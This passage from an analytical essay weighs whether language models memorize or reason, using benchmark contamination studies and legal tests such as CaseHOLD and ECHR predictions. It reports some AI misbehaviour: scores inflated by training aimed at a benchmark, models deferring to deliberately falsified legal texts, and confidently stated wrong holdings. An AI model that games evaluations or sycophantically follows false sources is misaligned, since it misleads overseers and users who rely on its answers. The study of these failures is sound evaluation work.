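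The third way is to write new cases. The writers control the facts, so they can match the new cases to an old set in length and difficulty, which is impossible with cases taken from the news or the courts. If a model then does worse on the new set, familiarity with the old one is a likely reason. But the writers have to establish the right answers themselves, and people who write to match an existing set tend to produce cases much like those already in it.

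### GSM1k

The best example of this design uses school arithmetic. GSM8k is a public set of word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and by mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems for a private counterpart, GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems passed this check, a high failure rate for a subject in which nobody disputes the right answer. People who write new legal cases would probably lose more. A further review left 1,375 problems,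 and the researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.

They then checked that the two sets really were alike. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two old models that could not have seen GSM8k scored about the same on both sets. With these checks in place, a simple subtraction means something:

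gap = accuracy on GSM8k − accuracy on GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues report a gap of up to 8% between scores on the public set and the new problems, though Al-Lawati and colleagues cite the study for a figure of 13%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the public set, whatever its size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, had almost no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

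Even the models with large gaps between their scores on public and new problems could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. Phi-2's public score was too high, but it mostly reflected an ability to solve problems the model hadn't seen.

Zhang and colleagues consider two possible reasons why the leading models had no gap. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8k out of the training data, or the models may have seen it but learned arithmetic well enough not to need the memorized answers. Mistral Large is evidence for the second explanation, because it is the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

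Memory of the test explains only some of the gaps. Models that assigned the GSM8k problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded the right chains of reasoning for GSM8k even if the problems never appeared in its data. Developers can also raise a score without the model having read any test questions, either by collecting training data that resembles the test or by saving several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

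### SWE-bench Pro

Programming tests can use a legal barrier as well as secrecy. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) took tasks from public projects under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. They expect commercial developers to avoid training on such code. This depends on the developers' caution, because the code is still on the web.

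The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks from other projects of the same kind, and 276 tasks from the private code of start-up companies. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the private ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The companies' code differs from the public code in many ways, so this gap is not clear evidence of memorization. Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the companies' code. The held-out tasks would make a much fairer comparison. Deng and colleagues set them aside for that purpose but did not report scores on them.

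In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure is well below the 41.8% that Deng and colleagues give for GPT-5, which suggests that some of the rise came from differences in how people ran the test.

The same publication estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Software agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix would pass. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro after auditing SWE-bench Verified, but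 withdrew that recommendation.

A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given these faults. The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, so a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 65.9%. Some broken tasks are easy to pass undeservedly because their tests check too little, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Passing all of those as well would raise the score to 75.3%. The best model must therefore have passed at least another 5% of the benchmark, or about 37 tasks, that the engineers considered broken for other reasons. It may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, or remembered them from the project's later history, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. The engineers may also have been too strict. The audit gives no estimate of contamination, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from memory.

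### When a private set resembles the public one

Scores on a private test set can overstate ability even if none of its questions have leaked. The clearest example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that developers cannot see.

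In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they believe models have overfitted to these tests anyway, meaning they have learned features of the tests that don't carry over to other tasks. The puzzle files represent colours as digits. The organisers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour code ARC uses. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this raised its score, or tell whether it was deliberate.

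The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could beat a private set without seeing it. The developer has a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will be close to one the model was trained on, so shallow generalization is enough to solve it.

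In this situation, comparing public and private scores is falsely reassuring. Practice on similar items raises both scores together, so the gap stays near zero however narrow the skill is. GSM1k has the same weakness because its writers worked from GSM8k examples. It can reveal that a model does better on GSM8k's own problems than on new ones, but a model that had practised on a million problems of the same type would show no gap.

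Suppose a company writes 200 cases about the right to a lawyer, nearly all involving a poor defendant who goes to prison. It publishes half and keeps the rest private. A model that has learned only that poor defendants without lawyers win will do equally well on both halves. Its score on the private half would show that it hadn't merely memorized the public cases, but wouldn't reveal that it will get Aubrey Scott's case wrong.

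### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed the third version with this problem in mind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are deliberately harder and mostly use different mechanics. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed it.

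The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Apart from a cap on very fast play, the score for a level is

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. A model with a very low total may therefore have completed some levels slowly. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 private games that the foundation uses for commercial models.

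ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the same set in September 2026. Astra was tested with the Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. This harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. With a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports widely compared this figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

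Astra had the same training in both harnesses, so memorized answers cannot explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. A test-taker may score low on unseen cases because it lost track of what it had already worked out, rather than because it lacked understanding.

Astra probably did not succeed by recalling particular games, because the games are private and differ from the public ones. A player that proceeds by trial and error scores badly, and in the second harness Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In the Standard harness, it wrote down each game's rules, the positions of objects and its plans in a compact shorthand. Astra had to rely on these notes in later turns, so they were part of how it played, unlike an explanation that a model writes after answering.

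OpenAI may still have trained Astra on many invented games of this kind. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude systems trained this way, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The private games have also passed through the companies' servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on all 25, but cautions that two of the models it tested came out after the games were public. The researchers hid the games' names but acknowledge that a model might still recognize a game from how it looks or behaves.

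### Problems that nobody had solved

The surest way to rule out a memorized answer is to ask a question that nobody has answered yet. Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, left behind hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 into a test. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and required that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal.

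There is no answer key, so the grading relies on Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, without internet access and within limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

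One of the five is about how many primes must divide at least one of the sums when any *n* different whole numbers are added in pairs. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that there are at least some constant times log *n* such primes. Erdős later asked for a proof that the number grows faster than log *n*, and Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √*n*. If *n* is a million, log *n* is about 14 and √*n* is 1,000.

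Astra solved this problem in all four of its attempts, and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs use three different arguments. The proofs also give bounds of different strength. A model reciting one stored proof would be unlikely to produce this variety. For two of the other problems, the answer was the opposite of what Erdős had expected, so a model that only repeated what mathematicians had written about them would have tried to prove something false.

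Solving an open problem doesn't necessarily take new ideas, because the problem may need only a small change to a known method that nobody had thought to try. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this was true of many Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier. They chose these 68 to make such easy solutions less likely, but say that experts will need time to judge how new the ideas are. The failures also don't show that the models were only reciting. Mathematicians had failed on the same problems, and a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

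### Retrieval or reusable methods

These results bear on a long-running dispute about what language models do when they appear to reason. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that models are good at "universal approximate retrieval", which means they piece together a likely answer from patterns in text they have seen, without looking up an exact record as a database would. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, hold that training on enough examples also gives models methods they can use on problems they have never seen.

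Kambhampati's group tests models on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and on Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the objects and actions but keeps the logic the same. Early models solved almost none of the renamed puzzles. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, solved 52.8% of them, though it did better on the ordinary version. The group described this as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning, but still considered o1 far from robust.

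Retrieval easily explains the gaps in the Phi and Mistral families, the drop on renamed puzzles and the errors on altered riddles, where similar text led to the wrong answer. If models learn general methods, changing the names in a puzzle should make no difference unless they apply those methods unreliably or often fall back on memory when a problem looks familiar.

The private ARC-AGI-3 games and the Erdős problems are much harder to explain as retrieval. Defenders of the retrieval thesis can reply that a new proof blends known techniques. That may well be true, but so does much of what mathematicians publish, and if retrieval includes such blending, no test could distinguish it from reasoning. The thesis makes a clear prediction only if its defenders specify how close existing text must be to the case being solved.

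A better reply comes from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), another paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, which argues that models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest plans for a reliable outside program to check. The Erdős test fits this description quite well, since the model could run its attempts through Lean until one worked. But Lean only rejects bad proofs, so the model still had to come up with a correct one within the budget. In ARC-AGI-3 the game also provides feedback, although every extra action lowers the score.

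Both sides may be right, because the same model may reason at some moments and rely on memorized answers at others. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) examined the internal activity of four models on six sets of questions and found a pattern associated with reasoning. When the pattern was weak, the models were in what the researchers call a "memorization mode" and did poorly on variations of familiar problems. Strengthening or weakening the pattern while a model was working reduced its errors. This fits the riddle results, in which a model could do well on one altered riddle and recite an old answer to the next.

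For legal interpretation, whether answers can be checked matters more than who wins the argument. Chollet and colleagues say that current systems can reliably automate a task if their training data covers the subject well and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. Law usually meets the first condition, but no program can certify that an interpretation of the Sixth Amendment is correct. Astra's proofs are good evidence that a model can go beyond its training text in mathematics, where Lean could reject each failed attempt. They are weaker evidence that it would do so in subjects where a bad argument can look as complete as a good one.

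### How test sets age

A set of unseen cases doesn't stay unseen. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe how quickly people copy new tests into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. Developers also adjust their systems to popular tests. *SWE-rebench* notes that people often build and tune programming agents on parts of SWE-bench, which can fit the agents to that test even if the underlying model was never trained on it. A private set stays useful for longer, but developers can still train on tasks of the same kind, as probably happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

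The Erdős set is going out of date unusually fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. No model Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so none could have learned the solutions that way, but later models might. Epoch's solution is to drop every problem solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will be fewer and probably harder, since easier ones tend to be solved first.

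Some testers plan for this from the start. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three open models of different origins reached 95% on it. They also withheld a few finished problems from every company, in case the rest leaked. Testers can also keep replacing the problems, though Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's.

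They would prefer to publish tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, it turns the words into a large set of internal numbers, and it needs only some of these to begin its answer. A tester could publish those numbers and keep the words secret. However, every model uses different numbers, so someone would have to translate them for each new model without distorting the question. Recovering the words from the numbers would also have to be impractical. Human experts could not read the published questions either, so it would be very hard for them to find faults like those in SWE-bench Pro.

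## Do language models remember court decisions or reason about them?

Legal tests for language models mostly use questions that courts have already answered in published opinions. This makes the answers easy to mark, but also easy to memorize. Researchers have twice checked how much of a model's score on one such test, CaseHOLD, comes from memory.

### Filling in a missing holding

When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding (the point of law it decided) in brackets. CaseHOLD blanks out the holding, and the model must choose it from five candidates. The four wrong candidates are real holdings from other citations, worded similarly to the right one. The test has 5,314 questions.

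Arvin reproduces a question drawn from an opinion on the Coast Guard's power to board ships. According to the passage, officers may inspect an American vessel "on the high seas" without a warrant, and may search it more intrusively if they have a reasonable suspicion. The passage then cites *United States v. Wright-Barker* (1986), with the holding blanked out. The right answer is that requiring reasonable suspicion for searches on the high seas satisfies the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The wrong options concern topics such as forfeiture and strip searches of prison inmates. All eight models in the study chose correctly. They might have remembered *Wright-Barker*, followed the legal argument, or noticed that only one option mentions the high seas.

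Matching text is enough for a fairly good score. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) trained a small, older language model on 42,509 CaseHOLD training questions, after which it answered 75.7% of the test questions correctly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a far more capable model, scored 75.2% without that training. The small model had evidently learned which holdings tend to go with which passages, and it probably did little legal reasoning.

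The task also leaves out the hardest part of using a precedent, which is deciding whether a case is relevant and what it stands for. The judge who wrote the passage has already done both. A model could correctly fill in the holding of *Gideon* in a later opinion without being able to determine whether Aubrey Scott should have had a lawyer.

### Replacing the case names

To test whether models were just recognizing the cited cases, Arvin had GPT-4o-mini replace every case name and citation with a plausible fictitious one. This changed about 10% of a typical passage. GPT-4o's macro F1 score, which on this test is almost identical to the share of correct answers, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728.

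GPT-4o changed its answer to 12% of the questions. Its score dropped only slightly, so its gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with forgetting a name, since small edits to a question can change a model's answer anyway.

The rewritten passages were also still recognizable. In Arvin's published example, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide* and the Fifth Circuit became the Sixth, but the statute's section numbers and a long quotation from the *Allstate* opinion stayed the same. A model that had memorized the quotation could have identified the case. Arvin considers the result encouraging but not conclusive.

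Demir repeated the experiment on 406 questions with ten models, one of which (GPT-4o-mini) Arvin had also tested. Six were ordinary generative models, and four were "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one further test, Demir removed only the citation of the case in question. In another, Demir showed the models only that citation and the five holdings. The table gives results for six of the models. Guessing would score 20%.

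| Model | Original passage (%) | Fictitious names (%) | Citation removed (%) | Citation only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Small | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

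The last column is good evidence of memory. A citation such as "*In re Bernal*, 207 F.3d 595 (9th Cir. 2000)" contains a name, a volume and page, a court and a year, but nothing about what the judges decided. Gemini still picked the right holding about three times out of four.

Replacing names with fictitious ones lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, and removing the citation lowered them by 0.5 to 5.2. Demir concludes that models have learned much of the case law but do not depend on it. This seems right in that the passage alone is usually enough to reach the answer. But if a model can reach an answer in two ways, its score will drop little when one is blocked, so the small drops can't show which one it normally uses.

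Recognizing a case sometimes seems to help. Removing the citation raised Gemini's error rate by nearly half, from 11.3% to 16.5%. But the smallest drops in accuracy amounted to only two questions out of 406.

A model could also reach the answer a third way, by having memorized the sentence that states the missing holding. The opinion that contains the passage is public, and the holding appears in it right after the citation. Demir acknowledges that the experiment can't rule this out. A tester could check by hiding the five options and asking the model to continue the passage from the citation.

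### What the options give away

Neither Arvin nor Demir tested the models on the five holdings alone, without a passage or a citation, so it is unclear how much of the 74.4% comes from knowing the case. The wrong holdings were picked to resemble the right one, so the right one may stand out as the option most similar to all the others. A name beginning "United States v." may also suggest a criminal case and make some options less likely.

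In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) ran a control on the legal questions in MMLU, showing only the four answer options and not the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 54.6% of the professional law questions and 84.3% of the international law questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of this accuracy may also come from memory, because MMLU is public and models can recognize its options.

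CaseHOLD's options may contain fewer clues to the answer, since they are all real holdings written by judges. GPT-4o-mini was given the same options as Gemini and scored only 34.7% from the citation, so obvious clues can't explain most of Gemini's score. But a stronger model might use subtler clues, so the gap between Gemini's 74.4% and the 20% expected from guessing is an upper estimate of what its knowledge of the cases contributed.

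### When the right holding is missing

In another experiment, Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar one from another case, and gave every question a sixth option stating that none of the holdings was right. When the correct holding was missing, the six generative models picked a wrong one in 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of the questions. The most cautious decision model, Jev, did so in 30.1%, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26.2% of the questions that had one, compared with 4.2% for Gemini.

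One passage cited *In re Bernal* after a remark that a court should not introduce a remedy just because it looks fairer in hindsight. When the true holding was not among the options, all six generative models chose a holding from a different case that sounds vaguely relevant, about claims and remedies that had not been pursued in time.

Neither explanation fits these errors well. A model that remembered the cited case should have detected that its holding was missing, and a model that followed the argument should have detected that no listed holding supported it. The errors look more like the result of choosing the closest match. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of those without a correct one, and its average stated confidence in these wrong answers was 91%.

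The test conditions may have made the models look worse than they are. Demir set them to the lowest level of reasoning above none and had them answer with only an option's letter. Some of the replacement holdings may also have fitted their passages reasonably well, and Demir did not check how often lawyers would reject them.

Lawyers who rely on AI tools have made this kind of mistake in real filings. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

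### Famous cases and obscure ones

If models rely on memory, they should do better on cases that people write about more often. *Large Legal Fictions*, an early study by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), found this pattern in four models, which did better on newer and better-known cases and on those from more prominent jurisdictions. The models were asked about random cases from the U.S. district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court, with questions ranging from whether a case existed and who wrote the majority opinion to what its central legal question was. ChatGPT 4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models also often accepted false premises in questions instead of correcting them.

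All four models are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current ones. The pattern is still informative because many of these questions test only memory. A model can't work out who wrote an opinion through legal skill, for example. It might therefore score well on famous Supreme Court cases and poorly on district court decisions. Demir cites a 2026 study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

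A similar pattern appears when models are given the text of the opinion. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one, as *Gideon* overruled *Betts*. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%.

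GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly in 82.5% of the pairs from 1954 onwards, 53.9% of those from 1882 to 1953, and only 35.3% of the 17 oldest. Gemini's scores fell much less, from 74.7% to 64.7%. The researchers attribute the declines to the archaic language and citation style of the older opinions. But GPT-5 may also have done better on the modern cases because it remembered from other sources what they overruled, and had less to remember about the old ones. Asking the same questions without the opinions would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not include that control.

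The form of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, Gemini correctly said yes for only 42.4% of the pairs and answered "unknown" for most of the others. A lawyer who can name the overruled case should easily be able to confirm that it was overruled. Qwen3, another of the models, correctly said yes for only 1.3% of the pairs. Because the supplied text contained the answer, a rate this low may be due to a fault in the set-up.

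GPT-5 and Gemini both scored 100% when the two cases were swapped and the models had to say whether the older one had overruled the newer. The researchers point out that the dates are enough to answer this. A model that always answered "false" would also have scored 100%.

### Recent judgments

Testing a model on recent judgments reduces the chance that it has already read the outcome. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 freedom of expression judgments that the European Court of Human Rights published from April 2025 onwards, because models in their early experiments had memorized older cases, especially popular ones. But GPT-5.4, the model they tested, has a training cutoff of 31 August 2025, so it could still have seen about half of the 30.

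GPT-5.4 read the Court's summary of the facts, the relevant national law, and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. It had to predict whether the Court had found a violation and give its reasons. The researchers tried three sets of instructions: one with little guidance, one with a legal expert's description of the proper method, and one based on the Court's own guide. They evaluated the results on 22 of the cases.

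The predictions were correct in 77% to 82% of cases. The Court had found a violation in 77% of them, so a program that always predicted a violation would have done as well as two of the three versions and got only one fewer case right than the third. A model could do this well through surface association, having learned that people whose complaints reach a judgment in Strasbourg usually win.

The written reasons looked much better. The Court normally asks whether there was an interference with free expression, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 nearly always went through all four steps, even without being told to. Three senior law students rated its coverage of the steps between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the instructions it was given. But these ratings were almost unrelated to whether the prediction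 was correct, with a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A model can learn the four steps without learning to tell which side they favour, as with the published reasons in *Gideon*. An example is *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. The Court accepted the restriction as proportionate because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. It also gave weight to a lower Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned.

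However, a wrong prediction does not always mean the model reasoned badly, because judges can disagree about proportionality and the model did not see the parties' arguments. The study also included only 22 cases, so it could not have detected a modest ability to predict decisions.

Another test of recent decisions, Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), uses private questions about Canadian cases that the company says are later than the models' training cutoffs. The best model, Grok 4.3, scored 79.3%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The models receive the relevant documents and have to find an important case, explain a term or calculate a figure. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain much of the score, but the test mainly measures how well models read legal documents, since they don't have to decide how a case should come out.

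### Changing the text of the law

If a model answers from memory, its answer should stay the same when someone changes the text it is given. Molfetta and colleagues tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered first without documents, then with the correct documents, and finally with documents the researchers had altered to point to a wrong answer. An alteration might change the date a rule took effect or widen an exception.

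| Model | No documents (%) | Correct documents (%) | Misleading documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

Molfetta and colleagues describe the collapse in the last column as sycophancy, excessive deference to whatever looks authoritative. They argue that law is especially vulnerable to it and that larger models are more prone to it. Their medical results only partly support the claim about law. With misleading medical documents, Gemini fell from 89.7% to 18.8% and Qwen3 8B from 68.1% to 18.9%, about as far as in law. The exceptions were the two GPT-OSS models, which still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly.

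A more favourable reading is that the models relied on the documents they were given. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the unaltered law. Gemini scored 14% with the altered documents, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it usually gave the answer that the false text implied. A model answering from memory would have stayed near 70%. The larger models also gained more from the correct documents than Llama did, and closer reading alone would make them more vulnerable to a false version.

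Whether this is a fault depends on the task. If a checker deliberately changes a rule and asks the model to apply the new version, the model should follow the text. But a model that is supposed to apply the law in force should notice when a date or an exception looks wrong. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading documents, but they seldom did.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) is a better test of whether a legally relevant change affects a decision. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an earlier experiment with 31 U.S. federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the judges had been swayed by sympathy instead of precedent.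 GPT-4o therefore responded to the legally relevant change, though the experiment covers only one kind of case. Because the judges responded differently, it is also unclear whose decisions a checker should treat as the accepted ones.

### A past case's outcome and its facts

A model could follow precedent by copying the outcomes of similar cases or by working out why those cases were decided that way. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two, using customer refunds and similar claims instead of court cases. They gave the model a written policy, a new request and three past cases, and changed either the decisions recorded in the past cases or the facts of those cases.

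One customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed an advertised feature. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to the company's discretion. The record contained three similar requests with weaker claims, including one from a customer who had owned the game for 200 days and played it for 120 hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request in none of six attempts when the record showed that all three had been refused, and in all six when the researchers changed only those decisions to approvals.

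Switching the recorded decisions from refusal to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate on 65 borderline requests by an average of 41.7 percentage points. This may be reasonable, since precedent is meant to ensure that like cases are treated alike. It also makes sense that, in a separate run, the effect shrank from 43 points to 9 when the past cases resembled a different request. But two of the three past cases in the game example fell under rules that excluded refunds altogether, so a careful reader would have asked why the company had approved them.

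The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases came without decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower if their facts supported approval than if they supported refusal. Perhaps the new request looked weak compared with stronger ones. The effect was about the same size whether or not human annotators thought the policy allowed the request, so it can't be explained as the model correcting its mistakes.

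A model that applied the policy to the customer's own facts should not have been affected this way. The researchers chose requests on which DeepSeek was already inconsistent, so the effects would probably be smaller in clear cases. But courts hear many disputes that are not clear, and a legal AI system that retrieves past decisions could copy a wrongly recorded result.

### Invented statutes and computer-generated cases

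Researchers can rule out memorized answers by inventing the law or the case. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme did this in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). GPT-3 had beaten earlier systems on a test based on real American tax law, but it did poorly on straightforward questions about simple statutes the researchers made up. This showed that success with real statutes might not carry over to unfamiliar ones, though GPT-3 is now several generations old.

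*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models distinguish a new case from a precedent, using computer-generated trade secret disputes. It described each case as a list of factors, types of fact that favour one side. A factor is a distinction if it helped the winner of the precedent but is missing from the new case, or if it favours the other side and appears only in the new case. If Gideon's case is the precedent and Scott's is the new case, Gideon's prison sentence is a distinction of the first kind.

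Some distinctions matter more than others. A lawyer can play down a missing factor if the new case contains another one that supports the same legal concern. The researchers call a distinction significant if one side can stress it and the other can't play it down in this way. They gave the models a diagram linking factors to legal concerns, and used a program to work out the correct answers from fixed rules.

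All six models listed the distinctions perfectly. When asked whether a given distinction could be stressed or played down, the five reasoning models scored between 64.8% and 92.1%, with GPT-5 the highest. They did much worse when they had to find every significant distinction in a pair of cases, scoring between 11.5% and 34.0%. A version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning scored zero on this task.

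In the last task, a single missing or extra distinction makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of four distinctions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get the complete set right only 41% of the time. The models may therefore have had some idea how to distinguish cases despite their low scores, but one would still have to check nearly every complete analysis.

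The models also reasoned longer when they got answers wrong. GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens on its wrong answers to the second task and 3,081 on its correct ones. The researchers interpret this as overthinking, but the same pattern would appear if harder problems took longer and produced more errors.

### Weighing recall against reasoning

Language models almost certainly remember court decisions. The strongest evidence is that several could match a holding to a citation alone far more often than chance or obvious clues would explain. But recall can't explain GPT-5's score of 92.1% on computer-generated cases, or why answers changed when someone altered a European law, so the claim that language models only recite the law is too strong.

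The evidence for reasoning comes mostly from tasks in which the model follows explicit instructions or uses a text that contains the answer. Interpreting a precedent often requires more. In *Scott*, the justices had to decide how broadly to apply a rule made for a man in prison, and neither the rule nor the facts settled that question. Among these studies, the Strasbourg cases come closest to requiring that kind of judgment, and the model did hardly better on them than a program that always gives the same answer.

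A larger set of new disputes would make the comparison fairer, particularly if lawyers matched them in difficulty to published cases, as GSM1k did for school arithmetic. The set would also need enough cases in which the usual winner loses, or a model could again score well just by predicting that side.

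## Does training on a governing text teach its principles or only its test cases?

People who test a commercial model on court decisions don't control which decisions it has already read. A company that trains a model on its own governing text has much more control, because it can show the model some cases, hold back others, and compare models that learned the text in different ways. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2026. Most were trying to prevent misconduct rather than study interpretation, but their results help show whether a model learns a text's principles or only how to handle the cases it trained on.

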